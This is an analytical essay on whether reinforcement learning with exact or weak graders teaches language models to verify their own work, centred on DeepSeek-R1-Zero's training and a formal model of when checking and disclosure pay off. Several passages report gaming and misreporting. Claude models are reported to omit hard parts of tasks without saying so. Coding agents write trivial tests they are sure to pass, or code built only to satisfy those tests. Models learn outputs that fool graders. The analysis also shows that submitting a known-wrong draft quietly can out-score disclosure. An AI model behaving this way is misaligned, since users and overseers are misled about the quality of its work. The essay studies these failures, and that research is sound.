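# Self-Verification Learned from Exact Graders, and Whether It Answers the Skip-Checking Argument

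## The skip-checking argument and the reply from reasoning models

Self-verification is when a model tests its own work before submitting it. For example, a language model might substitute its solution back into an equation, or a coding agent might run the program it has just written. Whether models do this, and how seriously, depends a good deal on how developers train them, and researchers disagree about whether training encourages or discourages it. According to the skip-checking argument, rewarding a model for results teaches it not to look for its own mistakes, because looking takes effort and may reveal a failure that would otherwise have gone unpenalized. The standard reply is that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek rewarded for correct answers in mathematics and code, began re-checking its reasoning without being taught to.

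### Base models, rewards and graders

A language model starts as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues text and does not yet answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a base model that is shown the question "What is the capital of France?" and may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Developers then train the model further. They can use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and an update makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

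*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model writes a group of attempts at the same question. Each attempt's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question four times, double-checks in two of the attempts, and gets only those two right. The update then reinforces everything in those two attempts, including the double-checking, although nothing in the reward refers to double-checking. If all four attempts earn the same reward, the update reinforces none of them.

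The grader is whatever assigns the reward. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing models that act over many steps with tools, sorts graders into programs, other models and people. It also separates the transcript of an attempt, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state the agent left behind. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Anthropic wrote the guide for evaluation, but the distinction matters at least as much when the score is used to train the model.

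An exact grader accepts an output if and only if it is correct. A weak grader often accepts wrong or unfinished work, or rejects good work. Its false acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) counts the verifiers of mathematics and code as exact. That is fair for a mathematics problem with one known numerical answer, although an answer matcher gives full marks to a right number from bad reasoning. It is more doubtful for code, since a test suite tries a limited number of inputs and a wrong program can pass them all. A grading program can also consistently measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

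### Checking in the text and checking with tools

Reasoning models write out their working step by step before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a template that put the reasoning before the answer, and the accuracy reward depended only on the answer. A model can check its work within the reasoning by redoing a calculation, trying a second method or substituting a result back, but the only evidence this gives it is more of its own writing. A model with tools can instead get evidence it did not write, by running a test, opening the finished web page or querying the database.

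For the dispute about training, the more important difference is probably whether the grader can see a failed check. If the grader ignores a model's reasoning, the model can correct an error it finds there and submit, having only written some extra text. When an agent runs a test that fails, the failure stays in the transcript, where a model or person grading the work may read it. If the agent cannot fix the problem, it has produced evidence against itself. Tool checks also tend to take more time, since a full test of a large program can take longer than writing the part under test.

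### The argument in steps

The skip-checking argument runs as follows.

1. Training reinforces what the grader rewards.
2. A check costs effort, and it may expose a failure.
3. The grader misses many failures that nobody exposes.
4. So a model that does not check scores at least as well as one that does.
5. So training yields models that skip checks.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar argument from the behaviour of finished models in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). On large, loosely specified tasks, he found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tended to leave out the parts that were harder, that they were more likely to get wrong, and that a program could not easily check. He tentatively guesses that, where the work was hard to check, reinforcement learning gave better scores to attempts that left out the pieces most likely to fail visibly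 and did not mention the omission. Leaving out part of a task is not the same as leaving out a check, but similar reasoning applies, because a grader notices a broken piece more easily than a missing one. With lower confidence, he also reports that the models seemed reluctant to test what they had built from end to end and preferred narrow unit tests that they could be sure of passing. He guesses that failed tests went together with poor reward in training, but allows that the models may simply have poor judgment about how to test software. He bases all of this on his own use of the models, not on training records, and describes it as guesswork.

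"Went together with" describes what training reinforces better than the wording of the argument's opening premise does. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) worked out how the average level of a trait in a model's outputs changes over one training step. If the trait can be read off the output itself, the change is ΔT = Cov(ω, s), where s is the amount of the trait in an output, ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that output's probability, and the covariance is taken over all possible outputs. This is the Price equation from biology, and it has no term for whether the trait earned the reward. To test it, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt and a reward for correctness only. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models ended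 up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

The same mechanism could make checking more or less common. If attempts that include a check are right more often, checking spreads. If attempts with a failed test are mostly ones that would have scored badly anyway, running tests becomes rarer, even though the tests did no harm. That would be a precise version of Greenblatt's guess. But Soubki and colleagues did not measure checking, and most of the debate is not based on measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which proposes another quantitative framework for the spread of traits, remarks that qualitative arguments currently dominate the subject.

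The premise about cost and exposure combines two separate deterrents, and *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) offers some evidence on their relative strength. Four models could look at safety evidence before deciding whether to deploy a system. When looking was free and carried no duties, all four looked every time. When looking took 60 points, against a reward of 100 for a successful deployment, the rate fell to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. A duty to fix any problems found had much less effect on its own. With free evidence, o3 looked in 86% of cases under such a duty, but in only 40% when the project might also be delayed or cancelled. The models almost never said they skipped the evidence because they preferred not to know. So exposure seems to deter mainly when it threatens the payoff, as it does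 when a grader marks down visible failures. The experiment shows that such deterrents work on models, but it tested finished models in scenarios with stated points and other people's systems, so it leaves open whether training made them sensitive to these deterrents.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that graders miss what nobody exposes. A grader that reads only the flight-booking agent's transcript will accept its announcement, but one that queries the database will not. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Yuqian Fu, who trains coding agents, describes models that go further. They reason about which tests the evaluation will probably run, write a couple of easy tests of their own and stop when those pass. Fu also gives an example from Google DeepMind's work in which an agent must write a test before the code. It tests only what the function returns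 for an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list.

An agent like this does check its work, but with a check that cannot fail. The argument's conclusion is plausible only as a claim about checks that have a real chance of finding an error. It would be false of current systems if it meant that trained models do no checking at all. The ten command-line agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) attempted a check after nearly every complete draft, though many wrong results survived.

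The argument also has a gap just before its conclusion. "At least as well" includes a tie, and a tie gives training no reason to remove checking or to encourage it. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a model to judge whether an agent has finished its task on a computer screen. Rewarding only correct verdicts would give the judge the same score whether it probed first or answered directly, so the method adds a term for probing to the reward. What happens in a tie may depend on where the model started. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a July 2026 post with simple simulations, two ways of doing a task earn equal reward, and training can exaggerate whichever one the model already favoured. To conclude that training leads to skipped checks, the argument needs either a disadvantage to checking that the reward reflects or a model that was inclined to skip from the beginning. Greenblatt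 suggests some possible disadvantages, such as a penalty on length, or a context limit that cuts off long attempts and fails them.

### Outcome training in general, or weak graders in particular

People use the argument to support two claims of very different strength: a universal one, that outcome-based training inherently discourages a model from checking its work, and a conditional one, that it does so when the grader is weak.

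The universal version of the argument is hard to defend when the grader is exact. A grader that accepts only correct outputs scores a failure badly whether or not anyone exposes it, so unexposed failures don't slip through. The only remaining reason to skip a check is the resources it uses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training reward had one part for accuracy and one for format, and neither penalized length, so even this reason was weak for a check inside the reasoning. Someone could still defend the universal version by claiming that checks always use resources and rarely find anything, but that is a claim about how good models are at checking and would need a separate argument.

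Redwood Research's post fits the conditional version. Greenblatt expects that the misbehaviour he describes comes mainly from poor incentives in how hard-to-check tasks are graded, and he finds less of it on ordinary software work that a program can test. Fu's account is also conditional, but it depends on how shallow the agent believes the grader to be, so a good grader would not help much if the agent thought it was a bad one.

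### The reply in steps

The reply from reasoning models also has five steps.

1. Models trained with exact graders came to re-check their reasoning.
2. The reward caused this.
3. The re-checking is real, in that it finds errors and leads to corrections.
4. So accurate grading makes checking pay.
5. So better grading would get agents to check their work too.

Models trained with exact graders learned to re-check their work, but this bears only on the universal version of the argument. One sound case is enough to refute a claim about all outcome-based training, but it could not contradict the conditional version, which makes no prediction about such a case. Guo and colleagues write cautiously that self-verification and reflection "seemed to emerge organically", and they name a reliable verifier among the things that made the result possible.

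To answer the universal version, it is enough that training made checking more common, because a method that does that does not discourage checking. People tend to claim more than this. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, selection neither increased nor decreased a trait that appeared in none of the possible outputs. If that holds for large models, DeepSeek's base model must already have re-checked its work occasionally, and the reward amplified the habit. The harder problem is that checking can become more common without helping the model. Ties can exaggerate a starting habit, and Soubki's traits can spread merely because they are associated with good answers. Either would explain a model that says "wait" more and more often with little benefit.

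It therefore matters whether the re-checking is real. If it consists only of words that sound like checking, it is not a counterexample to the universal version of the argument, which survives along with the conditional one. There is some reason to doubt that the re-checking is real. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models remain weak at verifying their own answers, and that training which improves their answers does not bring a matching improvement in verification, even on the same task.

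If those steps hold, accurate grading can make checking worthwhile, and the universal version is wrong. The conditional version looks somewhat stronger, since it asserts a contrast between exact and weak graders. The claims about the two kinds of grader are still logically separate. A weak grader might reward some checking, for instance if the errors it catches are ones a quick test would find. An exact grader might reward none if the model's checks are useless or use too many resources.

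Only the last step addresses the conditional version. It accepts the problem and proposes a remedy, but relies heavily on the evidence from mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools, according to Guo and colleagues, so all the re-checking they reported happened within the text, where a failed check leaves nothing for a grader to find. They had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because evaluation took too long. They thought a dependable reward was hard to build for tasks such as writing, and they warn that a model finds ways to exploit a learned grader as training goes on.

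"Better grading" also requires developers to fix several separate faults, since repairing one leaves the others in place. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* started with a setting where a program can compute the true reward exactly, then degraded the verifier in seven ways, including judging only outcomes, using an out-of-date policy and having a language model judge. An audit of the verifier alone, with a short pilot run, was enough to predict which kind of failure training would produce.

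Greenblatt is unsure that fixing the grading would be enough. He thinks that even with perfect incentives on the tasks companies now train on, the structure of some training environments might reward appearing to succeed, and a model could carry that habit into real work.

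## When a grader makes checking worth its cost

Both arguments are about expected reward, so a short calculation can show how much follows from their premises. Suppose a model writes a draft that is right with probability p, then checks it once. If the draft is wrong, the check detects the error with probability d (the detection rate), and the model repairs a detected error with probability r (the repair rate). If the draft is right, the check raises a false alarm with probability f, after which the model makes the draft wrong with probability b. The check has a cost of c, in units where an accepted answer earns a reward of 1.

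Checking turns a wrong draft into a right one with probability (1 − p)dr, and a right draft into a wrong one with probability pfb. The gain in correctness is therefore

D = (1 − p)dr − pfb.

An exact grader gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so checking changes the expected reward by D − c.

Suppose p = 0.5, d = 0.6, r = 0.5, f = 0.1 and b = 0.1. Of 1,000 drafts, 500 are wrong. The check finds 300 of these, and the model repairs 150. The check also wrongly flags 50 right drafts, and the model ruins 5 of them. That leaves 645 right answers instead of 500, so D = 0.145, and checking is worthwhile if its cost is below that. These numbers are illustrative, although the repair rate is close to the 49% average that *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* measured across ten command-line agents.

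The cost of checking, c, is harder to estimate. Checking has a cost even when the reward ignores length, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, because a model with a limited token budget could have used the same tokens for a longer first attempt. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compared these uses on two sets of mathematics problems and found that longer initial reasoning was the most efficient strategy it tested, although an explicit check did better than continuing an attempt. So c should include what the model could have gained by using those tokens another way.

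If repairing a draft just means trying again, the new attempt succeeds with probability p, so r = p and b = 1 − p, and the gain simplifies to p(1 − p)(d − f). A check helps if it flags wrong drafts more often than right ones, and it helps most when the model is right about half the time. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, proved a similar result for reasoning in many steps, where a model marks each step as right or wrong and retries the ones it rejects. With unlimited computation, checking does not lower accuracy as long as the rates of missed errors and false alarms add up to no more than 1.

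That is a low threshold, but a limited budget raises it, because each false alarm makes the model redo correct work. Yu and colleagues trained very small models on multiplication, rewarding only correct answers. The models' false alarms became rarer and their missed errors more common, even though the same kind of training could also make them check more often. An exact grader rewards D − c and does not reward d separately, so it can favour a check that finds fewer errors.

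### When the grader makes mistakes

Let A be the grader's false acceptance rate and B its false rejection rate, the probability that it rejects a right answer. An output that is right with probability q earns q(1 − B) + (1 − q)A on average, which equals A + (1 − A − B)q. Checking raises q by D, so it changes the expected reward by

(1 − A − B)D − c.

The factor 1 − A − B also appears in the theory of training with noisy rewards. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a group-based method like DeepSeek's. They predict that training moves towards right answers when the factor is positive, drifts when it is zero, and moves towards wrong answers when it is negative. Noise that leaves the factor positive slows learning without changing where it ends up. They tested the predicted change of direction by flipping rewards at random while a small model learned to write Python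 programs, and the direction of learning changed at about the predicted point.

A fixed cost changes this conclusion because the factor shrinks the benefit of a check but not its cost. With A = 0.6 and B = 0.05, the factor is 0.35, and the gain before cost drops from 0.145 to about 0.051. A check with a cost of 0.1 is then worth making under the exact grader but not under the weak one, so here the grader's mistakes determine whether checking is the better behaviour. If the cost is zero, checking is still worthwhile under the weak grader, so leniency alone does not support the conditional version of the skip-checking argument.

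An A of 0.6 is high but plausible. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, an answer-matching program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. The rate of false acceptance can be much higher when a response contains something that happens to fool the judge. When researchers submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases as answers, Qwen2.5-72B, a widely used open model, accepted them 66.8% of the time on average.

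That result also shows a weakness of the formula, which gives every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance. A model in training can learn to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the grader wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Once a model finds such a trick, A is close to 1 for the outputs it writes, and repairing them earns almost no extra reward. The formula also treats false acceptances and false rejections as interchangeable, but in Rad's experiments false acceptances did somewhat more damage at the same value of the factor.

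A weak grader does less harm if most of the errors it misses are ones the check would also miss. Suppose the grader accepts 60% of wrong drafts overall but only 20% of those the check can detect. The gain before cost is then about 0.11, most of what the exact grader would give.

### Checking to repair and checking to disclose

So far, a model that finds an error and cannot fix it has submitted the draft anyway and kept quiet. Now suppose it reports the problem, and the grader scores the report as a failure. This happens with probability (1 − p)d(1 − r), which is 0.15 in the example. Each of these drafts would have earned A on average if the model had said nothing, so honesty costs a further

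A(1 − p)d(1 − r).

With A = 0.6, the penalty is 0.09, which turns the gain of 0.051 into a loss of about 0.039. With an exact grader, both A and the penalty are zero. The table gives the gain from checking, before cost, for the same model under different graders.

| Grader | A | B | Gain if it keeps quiet | Gain if it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Answer matcher, mathematics | 0 | 0.104 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
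| Language model judge, mathematics | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.073 | 0.022 |
| Weak grader in the example | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.051 | −0.039 |
| Strict but fussy grader | 0 | 0.65 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

The fussy grader accepts 35% of right answers, the low end of what Gupta and Joshi report for answer matchers on general-science questions, and I assume it accepts no wrong ones. Its factor is 0.35, the same as the weak grader's, so it gives the same reward for repairs. But disclosure loses no reward under the fussy grader, because a wrong draft could never have earned any. The penalty for disclosure therefore depends mostly on false acceptances rather than false rejections.

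Ignoring false alarms, the gain for a model that discloses is (1 − p)d[r(1 − B) − A]. This is positive only if a detected error is more likely to lead to an accepted repair than the wrong draft was to be accepted unchanged. In the example those probabilities are 0.475 and 0.6, so the gain is negative.

Under the weak grader, the best of the three policies is to check and not disclose problems that can't be fixed, provided the check takes little effort. Not checking is second best, and checking and disclosing is worst. Training with such a grader should discourage disclosure first. It also discourages checking when the model can't check without disclosing, perhaps because other training has made it honest about what it finds, or because a failed test stays in a transcript that the grader reads.

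Economists have studied the same problem in companies. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) argues that firms learn more about the risks of their products when they may withhold bad findings, so a duty to disclose can leave everyone knowing less. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm whether or not it was careless, mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent. An exact grader resembles strict liability, since the model gets the same penalty for an error whether or not it admits to it.

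The exact grader removes the penalty for disclosure but doesn't reward it, since "I could not solve this" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that when a grader gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the model believes about which answer is right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. Declining also carries a small penalty. In the example, one in seven of the check's alarms is false, so a model that declined after every alarm would lose the points for some right answers.

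Kalai and colleagues suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and nothing for "I don't know", which makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds t. *TIAR* (2026) examines a training reward of this type, with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. When an exact grader gives that reward, the example's unchecked draft scores 0 on average, a quiet check raises the average to 0.29, and a check with disclosure raises it to 0.44, so disclosure now adds to the reward as well.

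But the deduction works only if the grader notices the error. If the grader accepts a wrong draft with probability A, the deduction must be larger than A/(1 − A) before the model does better by admitting the error. For A = 0.6 that is 1.5 points, so under a one-point deduction the model still gets a higher expected score by submitting a draft it knows is wrong.

Another approach is to reward a model directly for catching errors. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and a second to audit them. They rewarded the auditor for correctly flagging bad programs and adjusted the rewards as the two models changed. This reduced hallucinations on programming benchmarks by as much as 52%. It gets around the problem because the auditor checks another model's work and does not have to report its own failures.

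### Easy problems, impossible problems and checks as hard as solving

Checking helps less on easy problems because fewer drafts contain errors. If p rises to 0.95 and nothing else changes, D falls to 0.0055, and above about 0.97 it is negative because false alarms ruin more drafts than the check saves. Under an exact grader, checking is worthwhile only while p is below (dr − c)/(dr + fb). When c is 0.02, this limit is 0.90 in the example, and it drops to 0.78 under the weak grader, so poor grading also narrows the range of problems worth checking. Agarwal and colleagues derive a threshold of the same form for their auditor, which has less reason to audit as the programmer becomes more reliable.

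Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to reconsider their answers without outside feedback. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Gemini Pro's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.1%, while the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rose from 42.0% to 47.8%. They suggest that a strong model may already have corrected itself while reasoning. Repeated checks also become less useful, because each successful repair leaves fewer errors to find. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that kept revising flagged more of their wrong answers but also more of their right ones, until they broke more answers than they fixed. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that 85–95% of rechecks confirmed earlier work, but a check that repairs one draft in twenty can still be worthwhile if it uses little enough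 compute.

If r stays fixed, the formula makes checking most valuable when every draft is wrong. This is misleading for problems beyond the model, because a model that cannot solve a problem usually cannot repair its solution either. When p and r are both near zero, D is near zero however good the check is. Rad and colleagues point out that training also fails here, because the update has nothing to amplify if the model never produces a right answer.

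The check may still be good. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a task about reading frames, the stretches of DNA that a cell could translate into protein. Models almost never produced a valid answer, yet several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones. A user would want such a model to say that its answer had failed the check. An exact right-or-wrong reward is the same whether or not the model says so. With the weak grader in the example, disclosure lowers the reward by 0.36 per problem when p = r = 0 and d = 0.6.

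A reward that treats guessing and declining alike on impossible problems does not protect honest answers if all the training problems are solvable, because on those a guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than declining. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on mathematics with a reward for right answers only, then gave them questions that had no answer. The models declined at most 16% of the time on any of the three test sets, and usually less than 10%. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, Qwen2.5-7B declined 73–94% of unanswerable questions, though the smallest model hardly changed on two of the three sets. Accuracy on ordinary problems usually fell by five points or less, but by up to ten on a set of 40 contest problems.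 The study shows that rewarding disclosure can teach a model to disclose, but it measured refusals and not checking, so it leaves open whether the reward also makes a model check more.

In the last case, checking an answer is as hard as solving the problem. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* contrasts sudoku, which is slow to solve and trivial to check, with adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking is about as much work as doing the sum again. Suppose the model does the sum again and adopts the second answer whenever the two differ. If the attempts are independent, it turns wrong answers into right ones with probability (1 − p)p and right ones into wrong ones with probability p(1 − p). D is therefore zero, although the model has done the work of solving the problem twice.

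A third attempt can break the tie. If wrong answers never coincide and the model keeps its first answer when all three differ, D becomes (1 − p)p², or 0.125 at p = 0.5. This is nearly as much as the original check gained, but requires an average of 1.75 extra solutions. Real attempts are also not independent, so a model may repeat its mistake and treat the agreement as confirmation. *S²R* (2025) reports that models tended to verify by solving the problem again even when told not to, and that this method was biased towards judging answers correct.

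Stav and colleagues' results show how much the benefit of reconsidering an answer can depend on the type of problem, even for a single model. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. Reconsidering changed 17.9% of its answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. On expert-level exam questions, where the model had no simple test to apply and little relevant knowledge, reconsidering changed 11.0% from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. D is therefore about 0.18 on the logic problems and 0.025 on the exam, so a check costing 0.05 would be worth making on the logic problems but not on the exam, even with an exact grader.

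## What DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training reported

Most of the evidence that exact grading leads to re-checking goes back to a single training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described the run in a September 2025 *Nature* article and its supplement. The run started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### The set-up

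Developers usually fine-tune a base model on example answers before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped this step, an approach called zero-RL. They suspected that imitating people would limit the ways of reasoning the model tried, and they note that human-written answers often omit reflection and verification. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, later found some support for skipping fine-tuning in smaller models. Models first trained to imitate ordinary worked solutions were less accurate after reinforcement learning and developed less advanced reasoning.

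The training prompt did not mention checking. The accuracy and format scores had equal weights, and the format score mostly depended on whether the model put its reasoning inside the right tags. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models, which are networks that learn to score outputs, because they considered them open to exploitation.

The reward did not depend on length, so re-checking carried no direct penalty within the token limit, which was 32,768 for most of the training. But if re-checking used up the limit before the model gave an answer, the attempt presumably earned no accuracy reward.

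The run had 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, so the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts in all. According to the supplement, this took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs.

### The questions and their graders

Guo and colleagues list four subjects, and their programming questions came in two forms.

| Questions | Number | Output | Basis of the accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
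| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation | Match with a reference answer |
| Competition programming | 17,000 | A function or program | Hidden tests of correctness and speed |
| Bug fixing | 8,000 | Corrected code | Unit tests, some or all of which failed before the fix |
| Physics, chemistry, biology and related subjects | 22,000 | One of four to eight options | Match with the right option |
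| Logic puzzles | 15,000 | An option or a number | Automatic match |

These add up to 88,000 questions. But Guo and colleagues also say the run amounted to 1.6 passes through the data, and with 10,400 updates of 32 questions each, that would imply a set of about 208,000. The table may therefore not show the exact mix the model trained on.

The developers left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. Grading a proof means judging every step, whereas a program can grade a numerical answer by comparing two numbers. They therefore chose the questions partly for how reliably a program could grade them. This kept grading quality high throughout the run, so the run does not compare good graders with poor ones.

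The graders were still not all equally exact. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and the grader scores a lucky guess the same as a careful answer. Test suites are fallible too. When DeepSeek later needed tests for 7,655 competition problems whose official tests were not public, it had a language model write candidates. It then discarded tests that failed correct programs and kept a selection that exposed flaws in incorrect ones. Even with this careful method, a suite that catches known mistakes may miss new ones.

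### How the update rewards re-checking

The group-based method behind the run is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 attempts at a question, with enough randomness that they differ, and a program gives attempt i a reward r_i. The attempt's weight in the update, called its advantage, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

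The update then changes the network so as to increase the group's average of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i) A_i),

where ρ_i is the probability of attempt i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ_i within a band around 1, so the update gains nothing by making one good attempt enormously more likely all at once. There is also a penalty, with a weight of 0.001, for moving far from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest version every 400 updates.

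Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format, so the format score cancels out, and 8 of them include a re-check. Of those 8, 5 are right, compared with 3 of the other 8. The mean and standard deviation of the accuracy score are then both 0.5, so every right attempt has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. The re-checking attempts average (5 − 3)/8 = +0.25, and the others average −0.25, so the update pushes the model towards re-checking.

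One group like this is weak evidence that re-checking helps. Even if re-checking made no difference, the attempts that included it would account for 5 or more of the 8 right answers in about 31% of such groups, and 3 or fewer equally often. Over millions of attempts, these chance differences roughly cancel out, while a small real benefit adds up.

The size of the push depends on how hard the question is. Suppose 14 of the 16 attempts are right, including all 8 that re-check and 6 of the others. The gap in accuracy between the two halves is still 25 percentage points, but the average push towards re-checking is now +0.38, because the standard deviation is small when most attempts get the same reward, and dividing by it magnifies differences. Groups with identical rewards give no push. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, a project at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, found that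 nearly half of the groups in a similar run had identical rewards, typically because the model got every attempt at an easy question right.

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so a mistake that the model notices and corrects gets the same +1 as the correction. As with the traits Soubki and colleagues studied, an increase in re-checking doesn't by itself show that the re-checks worked.

DeepSeek's choice of algorithm, GRPO, may also have discouraged re-checking less than the more established method, PPO, would have. PPO trains a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. Guo and colleagues argue that this is difficult with long reasoning, since the model may later revise what it has written. PPO also usually penalizes the model at every token where it departs from the reference copy. These penalties add up, so they can implicitly penalize length. GRPO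 as DeepSeek used it puts the penalty directly in the training objective, which Guo and colleagues say avoids this problem.

### Accuracy, length and the "aha moment"

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The human average was about 38%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of the model's many answers to each problem. The average response also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

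Most of the improvement came on harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to about 90%. Re-checking should help most on hard problems, where the model has more errors to find, but any other improvement in reasoning would also show up mainly there. The gains were much smaller on practical programming. R1-Zero fixed 43.2% of the real software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant model built on the same base.

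To measure reflection, Guo and colleagues asked three experts to suggest words associated with it and combined these into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The total count of these words rose five- to seven-fold during training. Guo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning plays a key part in producing long chains of intermediate text, a more cautious claim than saying the model learned to verify its answers.

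The list is also a crude measure of checking. A model may write "but" and "however" in any argument, and "evaluate" is an ordinary instruction in mathematics. The figures appear to be raw counts, not adjusted for length. If responses became five times longer, the model would use five times as many of these words even if it reflected no more often per sentence.

The best-known evidence is a passage in which an intermediate version of the model had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, for a > 1. The model squared both sides twice and obtained x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Some lines later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues present this as the model learning to rethink, and describe it as an aha moment for themselves too.

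The passage is rather ambiguous evidence of self-verification. The equation the model had reached is correct and factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0. The remaining step is to substitute each solution into the original equation and discard those that squaring introduced. In the part that Guo and colleagues printed, the model instead starts over, squaring both sides as it had the first time. The lines they left out may contain an error, but the printed passage does not show the model finding one.

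### The longer limit at step 8,200

The word "wait" was almost absent from the model's output early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose in sharp spikes after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

But at around step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an attempt, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that this made both accuracy and response length jump. The limit, average length, accuracy and count of "wait" all rose at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused the others.

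The spikes may have appeared only because longer responses contain more of every word, in which case they are weak evidence about checking. Or the new limit may have made long re-checks worthwhile. On the hardest questions, perhaps all 16 attempts had been running out of space, which left the update with nothing to reinforce. With twice the space, some attempts could reconsider at length and still reach an answer, and the update would then favour them. In that case the grader did reward re-checking, but only once the developers had given the model enough space.

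The habit may also have been growing anyway. The model occasionally used "wait" between steps 4,000 and 7,000, before the limit changed, so the new limit can't explain where the word came from. If the spikes began between steps 8,000 and 8,200, something other than the limit set them off, but "after step 8,000" is too imprecise to show whether they did. Repeating the run from step 8,000 with the old limit would show whether the new limit caused the spikes.

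In the later *Ring-Zero* experiments, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained base models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters, doubling the length limit every 800 steps until it reached 64,000 tokens. On the smaller model, a limit of 32,000 tokens made responses nearly twice as long as a limit of 16,000 did, but barely improved the reward. Responses also kept growing on easy questions that the model already got right, which Tang and colleagues attribute to a training objective that gives longer responses more weight. This suggests that much of the growth in length in such runs has little to do with what a question requires.

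However, Zhang and colleagues found that reflective phrases became more common as training went on, even though the limit stayed at 10,000 tokens. They gave attempts that exceeded the limit an advantage of zero, so the update neither encouraged nor discouraged those attempts.

### R1-Zero and the released R1

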